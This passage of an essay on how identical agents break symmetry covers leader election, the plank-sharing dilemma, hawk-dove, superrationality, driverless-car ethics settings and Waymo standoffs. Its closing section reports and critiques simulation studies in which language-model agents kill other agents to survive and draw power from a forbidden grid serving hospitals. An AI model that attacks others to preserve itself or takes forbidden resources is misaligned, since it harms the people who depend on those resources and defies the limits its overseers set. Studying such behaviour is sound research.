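But their arrangement can help. The chapter also considers processors in a line. If each can tell left from right, its distance from the left end identifies it. If not, the line looks the same from both ends, and every processor except one in the exact middle has a counterpart at the same distance from the other end. By the same reasoning, three swimmers in a row could follow the rule that the middle one keeps the plank, because he has no counterpart. The rule wouldn't work for four swimmers, because a row of four has no middle swimmer.

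Itai and Rodeh get around Angluin's result by giving each processor its own source of random numbers. In each round, every processor still in the running becomes a candidate with probability 1/n, where n is the number still in the running. If there is exactly one candidate, it becomes the leader. If there are several, only they go on to the next round, and if there are none, all n processors try again. Two processors need two rounds on average, and even a very large ring needs only about 2.44.

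This method could go on forever, although a long run of failures is extremely unlikely. No method that relies on coin flips can guarantee a single leader within a fixed time. If one could, a programmer could write the same list of flips into every processor in advance and get a program that always worked without using chance, which Angluin showed to be impossible.

A related problem arises in the dining philosophers puzzle, where philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbors, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at once, they all wait forever for the one on their right. *On the advantages of free choice* (1981) shows that, under natural assumptions, no program without randomness can guarantee that identical philosophers avoid this. If they can choose at random, every hungry philosopher eventually eats, with probability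 one. The swimmers have a harder problem because they can't take turns with the plank.

Random choice can separate identical agents only if it gives them different results. If two processors' random number generators start from the same number, they produce the same sequence, and the processors stay identical. *The Topology of Randomized Symmetry-Breaking Distributed Computing* (2021) examines cases where the sources of randomness are correlated, which its authors believed nobody had studied before.

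The same difficulty can arise with a coin toss. Two identical swimmers who see the same coin land heads have learned the same thing, so each may announce that heads means he keeps the plank. The result of a public lottery must therefore identify a particular person. Drawing straws does this automatically, because each swimmer gets his own straw.

### Letting go at random

If the swimmers have no straws, each could privately let go with some probability *p*. One of them survives only if exactly one lets go. The first swimmer lets go and the second holds on with probability *p*(1 − *p*), and the reverse is equally likely, so the chance of saving someone is 2*p*(1 − *p*). If each lets go one time in five, this chance is 32 percent. It is highest, at 50 percent, when *p* is one half. Even then, both hold on a quarter of the time and both let go a quarter of the time, whereas a public lottery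 always saves one of them.

A single attempt of this kind may save fewer lives than a fight. In the earlier example of two equally strong swimmers, at least one survived 80 percent of the fights. A fight also breaks the symmetry, because a wave or a slipping hand eventually gives one man the advantage.

But the swimmers may have time for several attempts. If both hold on, or both let go and the plank is still within reach, they can try again, as Itai and Rodeh's processors do. The chance that somebody survives rises to 75 percent with two attempts and 87.5 percent with three, which is better than the fight. Once one man has let go alone, he has to stay off for the attempt to settle who keeps the plank.

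They can do better still by using time. Each silently picks a random second in the next minute, and the one whose second comes first lets go while the other watches and holds on. This fails only if they pick the same second, which happens one time in sixty. Or they can each think of a random number from 1 to 100 and call them out together, and whoever has the higher number keeps the plank. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) describes a similar method for processors without serial numbers, which can generate long random ones and make the processor with the largest number the leader, at a small risk of electing two leaders.

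Two swimmers can replace their private choices with a public lottery by calling out numbers, but this works only if both are honest. A swimmer who follows "save yourself" will call out 100 or wait to hear the other number first, and if both follow that rule, both will call out 100.

### A boat that sinks unless someone jumps

With more people, the problem is to get one person to leave without losing several. Suppose a boat holds *n* people and will sink unless at least one jumps. Anyone who jumps will die. The passengers all want to save as many lives as possible, but they can't hold a lottery, so each privately stays with probability *q* and jumps otherwise.

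A passenger survives if he stays and at least one other person jumps. He stays with probability *q*, and all *n* passengers stay with probability *q*ⁿ. His chance of surviving is therefore *q* − *q*ⁿ, and the average number of survivors is *n*(*q* − *q*ⁿ). This is the average number of people who stay, *nq*, minus the average number who die because everyone stays and the boat sinks, *nq*ⁿ.

If *q* is too low, more people jump than necessary, and if it is too high, nobody may jump. The best value is *n* raised to the power −1/(*n* − 1). For five people this is about 0.67, so each should jump with a probability of about one third. An average of 2.7 people would then survive, compared with four under a public lottery.

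| People in the boat | Best chance of staying | Average survivors | Survivors with a public lottery | Chance that nobody jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 percent | 0.5 | 1 | 25 percent |
| 5 | 67 percent | 2.7 | 4 | 13 percent |
| 10 | 77 percent | 7.0 | 9 | 8 percent |
| 20 | 85 percent | 16.2 | 19 | 4 percent |
| 100 | 95 percent | 94.5 | 99 | 1 percent |

In the boat of five, exactly one person jumps only a third of the time. More than half the time, two or more jump and at least one dies needlessly. Larger boats lose more people this way, but a smaller share of their passengers. With a hundred aboard, between four and five more people die when each person chooses privately than when they hold a lottery.

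These figures depend on the passengers sharing an agent-neutral rule. If each wants only to save himself, nobody will jump to certain death, and the boat sinks whatever its size. The nearest game in the published literature is the volunteer's dilemma, which the sociologist Andreas Diekmann introduced in 1985. *Let George Do It* describes it as a game in which everyone in a group benefits if at least one person volunteers, but only the volunteers make a sacrifice. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing only his own strategy. The game has just one such equilibrium in which everyone behaves alike, and in it each person volunteers with some probability.

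To turn the boat into a game of this kind, suppose a jumper has an even chance of swimming ashore. Self-interested passengers will settle on a probability of jumping that leaves each of them an even chance that nobody else jumps, since only then are staying and jumping equally safe. With five aboard, each stays 84 percent of the time, so nobody jumps and the boat sinks 42 percent of the time. If the same five wanted to save the most lives, each would stay 56 percent of the time and the boat would sink only 6 percent of the time. With a hundred aboard, the chance of sinking is nearly 50 percent if the passengers are self-interested and about half a percent if they want to save the most lives.

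### Hawks, doves and the holder's advantage

Biologists have studied how animals settle contests over something that only one can have. In the hawk-dove game, two animals compete for a prize, such as a territory, and each either fights or only displays. *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) gives general formulas for what each animal gains. The table applies them to a prize worth 4 and an injury worth −10.

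| | The other fights | The other displays |
|---|---|---|
| Fight | −3 | 4 |
| Display | 0 | 2 |

Two animals that fight are each equally likely to win 4 or lose 10, so each averages −3. Two that display are equally likely to get the prize, so each averages 2.

Maynard Smith and Parker look for evolutionarily stable strategies, meaning strategies that no rare alternative can outperform once a whole population follows them. Displaying every time isn't stable, because a single fighter among peaceful animals would win 4 in every contest. When an injury does more harm than the prize is worth, the stable strategy is to fight with a probability equal to the prize's value divided by that harm, here 0.4. A fighter then meets another fighter 40 percent of the time and expects 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 4, or 1.2. An animal that displays expects 0.6 × 2, also 1.2, so neither would gain by switching.

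A population can reach this balance if each animal fights in 40 percent of its contests, or if 40 percent of the animals always fight. Identical agents can do only the first, which again requires chance.

The animals do better if one of them is already holding the prize and both can see it. Under the convention "the holder keeps it", the holder fights if it has to and the newcomer retreats. The holder gains 4 and the newcomer nothing, so if each animal is the holder half the time, it gains an average of 2. Neither gets hurt, and a newcomer that fought would expect −3 instead of 0. The holder doesn't have to be stronger or need the prize more. The opposite convention, under which the holder gives way, is just as stable if holding the prize doesn't affect the stakes or who would win. Fights can still break out if the animals are unsure which of them got there first.

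Maynard Smith and Parker also analyse a contest of patience, which they call a war of attrition. Neither animal can attack, so both display until one gives up, and each loses more the longer the contest lasts. If all the animals waited for the same fixed time, one that waited slightly longer would always win, so the stable strategy is to wait for a random time. Under this strategy, all waiting times must do equally well on average, including giving up at once, which gains nothing. The animals therefore lose as much by waiting, on average, as they gain from the prize. Two swimmers who each hope the other will tire first are in a similar contest, and both get colder as it goes on.

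For a swimmer who cares only about his own life, though, even "the holder keeps it" isn't stable. An animal that retreats can look for another territory, but the swimmer will drown if he retreats, so he has nothing to lose by attacking. Maynard Smith and Parker find that contestants always fight when the value of the prize exceeds the harm from injury, and the plank is an extreme example. The convention can protect the man on the plank only if the other swimmer cares about something besides surviving, such as the rule itself or the holder's life.

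### Acting on a shared signal

When neither agent holds the prize, an outside signal can give them different roles, much as a traffic light does for drivers at a crossroads. The game theorist Robert Aumann described this idea in 1974 and called it correlated equilibrium. A random device gives each player a private signal, and these signals may be connected. The result is an equilibrium if no player could gain by ignoring his own signal while the others follow theirs.

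In the hawk-dove example, the device could pick one animal at random to fight and tell the other to display. The animal told to display knows that the other will fight, so it would expect −3 instead of 0 if it fought too. The animal told to fight knows that it will get 4 by fighting, and it would expect only 2 from displaying. Both therefore follow the signal. Before the device picks, each expects 2, as under the holder's convention.

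At the plank, a public lottery is a signal of this kind, and it breaks the symmetry between the two swimmers whatever their aims. Obeying it is an equilibrium if both want to save the most lives. The loser knows that the winner will hold on, so letting go saves one life for certain, while a struggle might drown them both. If each wants only to save himself, obeying is not an equilibrium, because the loser will certainly die if he lets go and has a 40 percent chance of surviving if he fights.

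### Choosing as if for both

Some writers think identical reasoners can cooperate in a way that ordinary people can't. If I know that you will decide exactly as I do, perhaps I should choose as if I were deciding for both of us.

The cognitive scientist Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, defended a version of this view that he called superrationality. He sent twenty friends a letter asking each to choose, without consulting the others, whether to cooperate or defect. Each player's choice was matched against the choice of each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators earned $3 each, two defectors earned $1 each, and a defector matched with a cooperator earned $5 while the cooperator earned nothing. Each player would therefore get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which defecting always pays the individual more, although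 everyone is better off if all cooperate than if all defect.

Hofstadter argued that if pure reasoning gives an answer, all good reasoners must reach the same one, just as two children in different states will both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. So either all twenty will cooperate or all will defect, and each of them does better if all cooperate. The economist John Roemer has developed a related idea called Kantian optimization. In its simplest form, each person chooses the act he would most like everybody to choose, instead of the best response to what he expects the others to do.

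Causal decision theorists reject Hofstadter's argument. They judge an act by what it causes, and one player's choice doesn't affect another's. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does: $5 instead of $3 if the other cooperates, and $1 instead of nothing if the other defects. One of Hofstadter's friends, Sidney Nagel, lost sleep because he wanted to cooperate but couldn't justify it. He reasoned that his choice wouldn't affect anyone else's, so he might as well treat the others' choices as fixed, and he defected. In the letter, Hofstadter had asked his friends whether they would choose differently if they knew all the other answers were already in.

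*Hofstadter's Superrationality*, a post on LessWrong, quotes his reply that he wasn't assuming any mystical causality. He meant only that reasoning which leads one rational person to cooperate will lead the others to cooperate too. A causal decision theorist can accept this and still object that my choice doesn't cause my copy's choice, though it may be excellent evidence of it. In the same way, a falling barometer is good evidence of a storm, but holding the needle still wouldn't prevent the storm.

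Hofstadter has the stronger practical case for exact copies that don't use chance. One copy can't defect while another cooperates, so each copy earns $57 if they accept his argument and $19 if they reject it. The causal theorist can answer that the copies profit from being cooperative types, and that each would still have earned more by defecting while the others' choices stayed the same. That answer explains why the $57 doesn't refute causal decision theory, but someone deciding how copies should reason still has reason to prefer $57 to $19.

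The argument is much weaker for people who are only roughly alike. Of the first seven friends whose replies Hofstadter describes, five defected, and one of the two cooperators had flipped a coin. Anyone who cooperated because he expected the others to reason as he did would have been wrong about most of them.

In the plank case, the dispute matters less if the swimmers want to save the most lives. If each swimmer reasons as though he is choosing for both, he should let go with a probability of one half. A causal decision theorist who thinks the other man has an even chance of letting go will find his own two options equally good, so he can also toss a coin, though he has no reason to prefer doing so.

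The two views differ much more about self-interested passengers in the boat of five. If each chooses as if for all five, he will decide to jump a third of the time, because this maximizes his own chance of surviving, at about 53 percent. Suppose one passenger then draws "jump". If the other four follow their own random choices, he has an 80 percent chance of surviving if he stays, so a causal decision theorist stays. All five reason like this, so nobody jumps and the boat sinks. A passenger who still reasons for everyone in his position sees that he would drown anyway if everyone who drew "jump" stayed. Neither option benefits him, so he will jump only if he cares at least a little about the others.

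### Who lets go?

Choosing as if for both people works in the prisoner's dilemma because the best outcome is for both to do the same thing. At the plank, both die if they do the same thing. Roemer's question, which act I would most like everybody to choose, therefore has no good answer here unless letting go with a probability of one half counts as an act.

Hofstadter invented a puzzle with the same structure, the Platonia dilemma. A trillionaire tells twenty people that he will give a billion dollars to whoever sends him a telegram, provided that exactly one of them does. They can't communicate with each other. If they all conclude that they should send one, nobody wins, and the same is true if they all conclude that they shouldn't. The best they can do is to act at random, each sending a telegram with a probability of one in twenty. Even then, the chance that exactly one telegram arrives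 is about 38 percent.

The hawk-dove game hides this difficulty. If every animal chose as if choosing for all of them, none would fight and each would have an expected payoff of 2. But two animals that only display still have one prize between them, and Maynard Smith and Parker assume that they settle who gets it without wasting much time. The swimmers have to find a way to settle who gets the plank.

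Identical reasoning can still help two swimmers who differ in some way that both can see. Suppose one is on the seaward side of the plank and the other on the landward side. If both conclude "I keep the plank", they conflict because each means himself, but they can both act on "the seaward man keeps it". Two strangers might propose different rules, one based on position and the other on age, and drown while arguing. Copies would pick the same rule without discussion. Deciding by position may not be fair, though, and if fairness is part of their shared rule, they may prefer to draw lots.

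After the draw, the two men are no longer in the same position. The loser can't assume that the winner will do whatever he does, because the winner is supposed to hold on. If the loser wants only to save himself, he has a reason to obey the result only if he still reasons as he did before the draw, when accepting it gave each man a better chance of living than a fight would have.

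## What changes when many machines run the same rule?

Two driverless cars from the same company may run exactly the same software, whereas two human swimmers always differ in some way. The software's designer decides what every car in the fleet will do, so when two of these cars meet, the designer has already chosen for both. A human driver who sees another car coming towards her chooses only for herself and has to guess what the other driver will do.

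This matters more as the rule becomes more common. If one car in ten runs it and cars meet at random, only one meeting in a hundred is between two cars that run it, so the designer can think mostly about human drivers. If half the cars run it, a quarter of meetings are between two such cars.

The designer can also ignore most of the dispute about Hofstadter's twenty friends, because a designer's choice causes what every copy does, while no friend's choice caused another's.

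### One decision or a hundred

In a 2021 post on the London School of Economics' philosophy blog, the philosopher Johanna Thoma argued that machine ethics too readily considers decisions one at a time. Her main example is the Moral Machine, a website that asked people around the world what a self-driving car should do in an unavoidable crash, such as whether to hit an obstacle and kill its passengers or swerve and kill the same number of bystanders. Questions like this treat the car as if it were one driver. But designers and regulators settle thousands of such cases at once, which nobody did when each driver decided alone.

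Thoma illustrates the difference with the example of a rescue center that can send its team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has an even chance of saving three people or nobody. The second choice saves 1.5 people on average, but Thoma thinks someone could reasonably prefer the first, to be sure of saving somebody.

If a designer has to fix one answer for a hundred such choices, always taking the safe option saves a hundred people, while always taking the gamble saves 150 on average. Thoma puts the chance that repeated gambling saves fewer than a hundred at less than 0.5 percent (it is about 0.04 percent). The caution that seemed reasonable in one case now almost guarantees a worse result. Still, Thoma thinks the right viewpoint may vary with the context, so the designer's need not always take priority, and that designers can't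 satisfy both.

The calculation assumes that the hundred gambles are independent, but copies of one program can easily break that assumption. If every gamble depends on the same map, and the map is as likely to be wrong as right, the center saves either 300 people or nobody, so repeating the choice gives no protection against bad luck.

Thoma also gives a simpler reason to switch from the driver's viewpoint to the designer's, and it matters more for shared rules. When the result of one car's act depends on what other cars do, a driver has to take the other cars' behavior as fixed, while a designer can change the behavior of all the cars at once.

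### Two cars on a single-lane road

In a hypothetical case, two identical cars, each with one passenger, meet on a single-lane road too late to stop. If both hold course, each passenger has a 90 percent risk of death. A car that swerves puts its own passenger at a 20 percent risk, and the other passenger is safe if his car holds course.

| This car | The other car holds course | The other car swerves |
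|---|---|---|
| Holds course | Own passenger's risk 90 percent; 1.8 deaths expected | Own passenger safe; 0.2 deaths expected |
| Swerves | Own passenger's risk 20 percent; 0.2 deaths expected | Own passenger's risk 20 percent; 0.4 deaths expected |

Suppose first that both cars run "protect my passenger". Each car should then do the opposite of what the other does. If the other car will hold course, this car should swerve, because that cuts its passenger's risk from 90 percent to 20 percent. If the other car will swerve, this car should hold course. "Minimize deaths" leads to the same choices. Swerving when the other car holds course cuts expected deaths from 1.8 to 0.2, and holding course when the other car swerves cuts them from 0.4 to 0.2.

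Two copies that make the same calculation at the same moment can't choose differently. If the software predicts that an oncoming car will hold course, both cars swerve, and 0.4 people die on average. If it predicts that an oncoming car will swerve, both hold course, and 1.8 die on average. The second prediction might even be better supported, if the fleet's cars had always swerved in the past.

Software that recognizes the other car as a copy can do better by comparing only the two cases in which both cars do the same thing. It will then swerve, again under either rule, but the expected 0.4 deaths are still twice as many as necessary. Choosing at random lowers the average only to about 0.38 at best, when each car swerves with a probability of eight in nine, because both cars still swerve most of the time.

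The third rule is "minimize deaths, and the lower registration number yields". One car swerves, the other holds course, and the expected number of deaths falls to 0.2. As with the identical processors, the cars needed something that told them apart. A passenger who is equally likely to be in either car now has a 10 percent risk, compared with 20 percent when both swerve. (Someone who owns the car with the lowest number in the country might still complain, because it would yield in every such meeting.)

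Breaking the tie by registration number works just as well when added to the rule "protect my passenger". Once the lower-numbered car's software can predict that the other car will hold course, swerving is the safest thing it can do for its own passenger. By contrast, the loser of a draw at the plank gains nothing for himself by letting go.

The cars' aims matter more if swerving is deadlier. Suppose the road runs along a cliff and a car that swerves puts its passenger at a 95 percent risk of death. A car that protects its passenger now holds course whatever its number, so when two such cars meet, 1.8 people die on average. When two cars that minimize deaths meet, the one with the lower number swerves, and 0.95 people die on average. Everyone would be safer if all cars minimized deaths, but a passenger whose car has the lower number in an encounter would be slightly safer if it held course.

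### The case for a mandatory setting

If buyers could choose their car's rule, many might choose the one that protects them. In a 2017 article, Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller compared a personal ethics setting, which each passenger chooses, with a mandatory ethics setting, which the state imposes on every car. They argued that personal settings would lead to a prisoner's dilemma, and that a mandatory setting is therefore in everyone's interest.

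*Autonomous cars* (Pan, 2022), a set of slides on the article, gives its example of two cars and three people, each equally likely to be in either car. On average, 1.5 people die if all the cars are selfish, and one dies if they all minimize harm.

These numbers are for a simple crash in which one car carries two people, the other carries one, and everyone in one of the cars will die. A car on the selfish setting always prioritizes its own passengers, while a car set to minimize deaths does so only if it carries two people. If both cars prioritize their own passengers, chance decides which car's passengers die. The table shows your risk of death if your setting controls whichever car you are in.

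| Your setting | Everyone else's setting is selfish | Everyone else's setting minimizes deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 50 percent | 17 percent |
| Minimize deaths | 67 percent | 33 percent |

Whatever the others choose, a selfish setting lowers your risk by about 17 percentage points. But if everyone reasons like this, everyone's risk is 50 percent instead of 33. Gogoll and Müller add that even people who begin with the moral setting will switch once they realize that selfish drivers are taking advantage of them. Bracanović's *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* quotes their conclusion that the state should require every car to follow one maxim: "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

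The argument assumes that most people would choose a selfish setting, but the evidence for this is mixed. Bracanović cites a poll in which 64 percent of participants said they would even sacrifice a child to save themselves. He also cites research in which people wanted others to travel in cars that minimized casualties but had an incentive to choose cars that protected their own passengers. But researchers including Boshammer and Stephan put people through simulated driving dilemmas and found them surprisingly willing to sacrifice themselves. Behavior in an experiment may not predict what people would choose when buying a car for their family. Still, if most buyers did choose to minimize deaths, the state would have less reason to force them to.

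The assumption about who sits where matters more. Under the mandatory setting, someone who always drives alone would die in every crash of this kind, compared with half of them if all cars were selfish, while someone who always shares a car would never die in one. The setting lowers a person's risk only if he is alone in fewer than half of these crashes, as in the example, where each person is alone in a third of them. It is therefore in everyone's interest only if nobody is alone in half or more of the crashes, or if people have to choose before they know how often they will be alone.

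Bracanović rejects both settings and thinks cars should have no rules for choosing one human life over another. He objects that a mandatory setting transfers a life-or-death decision from the individual to the state, which then uses some people merely as a means to save others. Germany's Ethics Commission on automated driving similarly held in 2017 that lives must not be "offset" against each other. Bracanović also argues that utilitarians should worry about public fear. He compares the mandatory setting to a hospital that kills a healthy patient and gives his organs to five others, which would make people who heard of it afraid to go to the hospital.

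The hospital comparison is unfair to Gogoll and Müller in one respect, because the healthy patient was in no danger until the doctors chose him, whereas the people in both cars are already in danger. Selfish cars could frighten people too. Bracanović's objection about consent is harder to answer. He rejects the reply that citizens could vote to accept the setting, arguing that a majority can be morally wrong. Gogoll and Müller can appeal to each person's interest instead of a vote, but someone who always drives alone has no interest in accepting the setting.

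A car with no ethics setting still needs an instruction to hold course or swerve on the single-lane road, and it isn't obvious what that instruction would be. Bracanović could probably accept "the lower number yields", since it works like a right-of-way rule and doesn't compare the two passengers' lives, though it does decide which of them bears the risk.

Yoo (2023), an economics dissertation, favors several ethical values over a single one. It gives two types of driverless car different moral preferences and uses game theory to design incentives for them and for human drivers. Variety can also settle which car gives way on the single-lane road. A car that always swerves and a car that always holds course will pass each other with only 0.2 expected deaths. But nothing ensures that opposite types will meet. If half the cars always held course and half always swerved, the average would be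 0.65 deaths, more than if every car swerved.

Gogoll and Müller's example has no tie because three people can't divide equally between two cars, so the mandatory rule requires the car with one passenger to give way. When each car carries one passenger, "minimize the harm" is the second rule on the single-lane road, and requiring it by law doesn't determine whether either car should swerve.

### Ethical dilemmas in strategic games

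In *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games*, Naumov and Yew (2019) define a dilemma for situations in which the outcome depends on what several agents do. An agent faces a dilemma between several statements if each action available to the agent guarantees that a particular one of them will be true, whatever the other agents do, and no shorter list of the same statements meets that condition. The second requirement excludes irrelevant alternatives.

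In the simplest case, an agent faces a dilemma because she can only go left, which kills Alice, or right, which kills Bob. Suppose she can also leave the choice to chance, so that one of them will die but nothing determines which. She then no longer counts as facing a dilemma, because she can avoid guaranteeing either person's death.

The definition gives a sensible result for the plank. If the plank sinks when both men hold on, each swimmer faces a dilemma between "I die" and "he dies", because he guarantees his own death by letting go and the other man's by holding on. On the single-lane road, nothing either car does guarantees anyone's death, so the situation isn't a dilemma under the definition, though the passengers might consider it one.

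Naumov and Yew's traffic example has four pedestrians stranded on a four-lane highway and two self-driving cars, A and B, that can't stop in time. Each car can drive straight on, pull left, or pull right into a bus. If both go straight or both pull left, they stay in different lanes and kill the pedestrians. If one goes straight and the other pulls left, they crash head-on and their passengers die. A car that pulls right kills its own passengers and some of the people on the bus. So A can either pull right, which guarantees those deaths, or make another move, which guarantees one of three other disasters: the pedestrians die, the two cars collide, or B hits a bus.

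In 2016, Christoph von Hugo, a safety manager at Mercedes-Benz, said that a self-driving car's first priority should be to save the person inside it. (The company later withdrew this, stating that German law doesn't permit a decision in favor of one person and against another.) Naumov and Yew add such a policy to the dilemma as a limit on sacrifice. A car may not do anything that guarantees more deaths among its own passengers than the unavoidable minimum, so car A may not pull right.

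If both cars follow this policy, the result depends on whether it restricts each car separately or the pair jointly. If it restricts each car separately, A is allowed to go straight, because that alone doesn't guarantee a crash, and B is allowed to pull left for the same reason. If they do both, the cars crash and the passengers of both die, even though each car followed the policy. If the policy restricts the pair's joint decision, the cars must both go straight or both pull left, and the pedestrians die.

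Naumov and Yew think von Hugo meant the policy to restrict each car separately. Otherwise, they argue, a fleet might sacrifice one Mercedes passenger to save two in another Mercedes, which seems to contradict his promise to whoever is inside the car. Buyers who want that promise therefore have to accept that it doesn't fully protect them from other cars following the same policy.

In this example, the passengers survive only if the cars act alike, so identical cars are safer for them. Two copies that always go straight never hit each other, but two cars that chose at random between straight and left would collide half the time. On the single-lane road, by contrast, the cars have to act differently.

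### Standoffs on real streets

Driverless cars from the same fleet have blocked each other in real traffic. The documented standoffs of 2025 and 2026 were failures of coordination, and none of the cars was choosing who should live. Most involved Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company.

The largest happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to the traffic lights. Waymo told Fortune (2025) that its cars are designed to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but that the scale of the outage created unusual conditions. One resident counted five Waymos crowding a single junction. According to GSMinfo's *Погасли светофоры — и роботакси замерли*, a Russian-language summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, many cars froze, as they do when they can't interpret a situation. They normally contact remote staff, but the staff couldn't keep up. Cars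 stopped for two minutes or more nearly 1,600 times, and workers had to clear about 60 by hand. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, so a failure of coordination can still put lives at risk.

Stopping and contacting a person is a sensible rule for one car that can't handle a situation. When the same event affects the whole fleet, all the cars need help from the same limited number of people. The blackout also shows why Thoma's assumption of independence matters, since one cause made hundreds of cars fail on the same day.

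Something similar happened after the fireworks on July 4, 2026. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic in the Presidio, a large park, and some ran out of power and needed a tow. In Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I'm home*, the company said that unplanned road closures contributed to the congestion. Human drivers got stuck too, so the cars' shared software was only part of the cause.

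A fault that would hardly be noticed in one car can fill a street when a whole fleet shares it. In Atlanta, empty Waymos kept driving into the same dead-end street to turn around, and a resident's sign warning about children made matters worse. ClubAlfa's *Waymo self-driving cars repeatedly invade a quiet Atlanta neighborhood* reports that as many as eight got stuck there at once, while BGR's *Driverless Waymo Taxis Are Bugging Out In Atlanta* puts the number at a dozen or more. Waymo called the problem a routing issue and said it had fixed it.

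The incident people called a "Waymo standoff" happened in San Francisco on December 6, 2025. Waymo told California Insider that two empty cars had touched at low speed during a multi-point turn on a crowded dead-end street (*Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness*). ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) reports that a third Waymo, coming the other way, apparently stopped when it sensed them. Company staff drove the first two back to the depot. We can learn little about identical rules from the third car's behavior, because any careful driver would have stopped for the accident.

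The closest match to two copies waiting for each other is a video from Miami Beach that shows two Waymos facing each other, motionless, at an intersection (Miami New Times, *Waymo standoff blocks Miami Beach intersection*). After some seconds, one turned right. The newspaper couldn't establish when this happened, and Waymo gave no explanation. A timer, a remote worker or a gap in the traffic could have broken the tie.

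Cars with different software also get stuck. On a narrow street in Austin, Texas, a Waymo met a car from Zoox, a rival company, while a Tesla Cybercab waited behind parked cars. World Journal's *誰會讓路？* describes a video in which the Zoox backs up until a parked car stops it, while the Waymo keeps edging forward although it seems to have room to pass. A tie-breaker in Waymo's software alone wouldn't have been enough, because the other companies' cars would have had to follow it too.

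## What do simulated agents do when not all of them can survive?

So far, researchers have created lethal shortages among artificial agents only in simulations. Most of these agents are language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to continue the text they are given. The researchers' software describes a situation, the model replies with an action, and the software works out the result and describes the next situation. When an agent "dies", the software stops prompting the model for that agent's actions.

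### Two agents and no food

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, adapted Sugarscape, a simulation from the 1990s in which simple agents gather food on a grid. In one test, they placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. An agent used one unit per step if it stayed still and two if it moved, and it died when it ran out. Each agent could wait, search for food, send messages, give energy away, or kill the other and take its energy. The instructions described these actions but set no goal.

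Masumori and Ikegami tested eight models from OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). They then repeated the test with an extra sentence telling each agent that it was a player in a simulation game. The table gives the percentage of trials with an attack or a gift of energy.

| Model | Attack | Sharing | Attack, "game" | Sharing, "game" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 0 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
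| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 16.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 83.3 | 0 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Masumori and Ikegami don't state the number of trials, but their standard deviations suggest that they ran only six for each model and prompt. Every figure is also a multiple of one sixth. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 made 0.333 gifts per trial on average, with a standard deviation of 0.816. Two gifts in one trial and none in the other five would give those numbers.

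GPT-4o therefore probably attacked in five of six trials, and in one of six when the prompt mentioned a game. If mentioning a game had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur by chance about 8 percent of the time. The counts of zero attacks are also weak evidence, because a model that attacks a third of the time has about a 9 percent chance of not attacking in any of six trials.

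The abstract reports attack rates of over 80 percent "in the strongest models", but only GPT-4o reached that level. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are both newer, never attacked. Masumori and Ikegami also conclude that larger models are more aggressive, although Gemini 2.5 Flash, the smaller of the two Gemini models, attacked as often as Pro. (They describe the effect of the extra sentence on Flash the wrong way round. Its attacks stopped when the prompt mentioned a game.)

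Killing couldn't save either agent in this test. With no food on the grid, the killer gained at most 20 more steps before it ran out of energy too. But the agents could see only a few squares around them, so they couldn't know the grid was empty. Their situation was more like that of Dudley's crew, who killed Parker in the hope that a ship would come, than that of two swimmers at a plank. In many trials, the two agents searched for food together until both died.

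Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o attacked less in the "game" because it had treated the original version as a real threat, and they write of "genuine survival instincts". A simpler explanation is that the extra sentence changed the kind of text the model was continuing. Another of their tests counts against a general instinct. They told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a strip of poison and warned that stepping on it would kill them. GPT-4o obeyed in a third of the trials, but GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed every time.

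Nobody seems to have published a replication of the two-agent test, with the same models or newer ones. In the closest later experiment, *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) put sixteen agents on a grid, all running the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Eight sites each produced three units of food per turn, or 24 in total, and Pasichnyk varied how much each agent needed. The second column below shows the most agents that 24 units could feed if none was wasted.

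| Food each agent needs per turn | Agents the food could support | Survivors out of 16 | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (two games) | 12 | 3 and 4 | 76 and 85 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 63 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 61 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 39 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 19 |

In every game, more agents died than the food shortage required. Greater hunger didn't make attacks more frequent. The harsher games had fewer attacks, mainly because the agents died sooner, and attacks made up roughly a tenth of all actions in both the harshest and the mildest games. Most settings were run only once, so the exact numbers are unreliable.

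### When sharing would save everyone

*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) tested whether agents would share if that was enough to keep them all alive. In its simulation, DECIDE-SIM, four copies of one model have to last 13 turns. In the hardest version, each starts with 10 units of power and needs 12.5, and a shared battery holds the 10 units they lack in total. All four survive if each takes 2.5, but an agent may take up to 5 at a time. It can also get 10 units from a forbidden power grid, described in the instructions as supplying hospitals and homes. Agents could also give each other power, but they rarely did.

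Mohammadi and Yavari ran this version ten times with each of eleven models and sorted the models into three overlapping types. "Ethical" models almost never used the grid, "exploitative" models used it heavily, and "context-dependent" models changed their behavior when power was scarce. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash used the grid 36 times per game on average, and all its agents survived. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it once in ten games, and only 45 percent of its agents survived.

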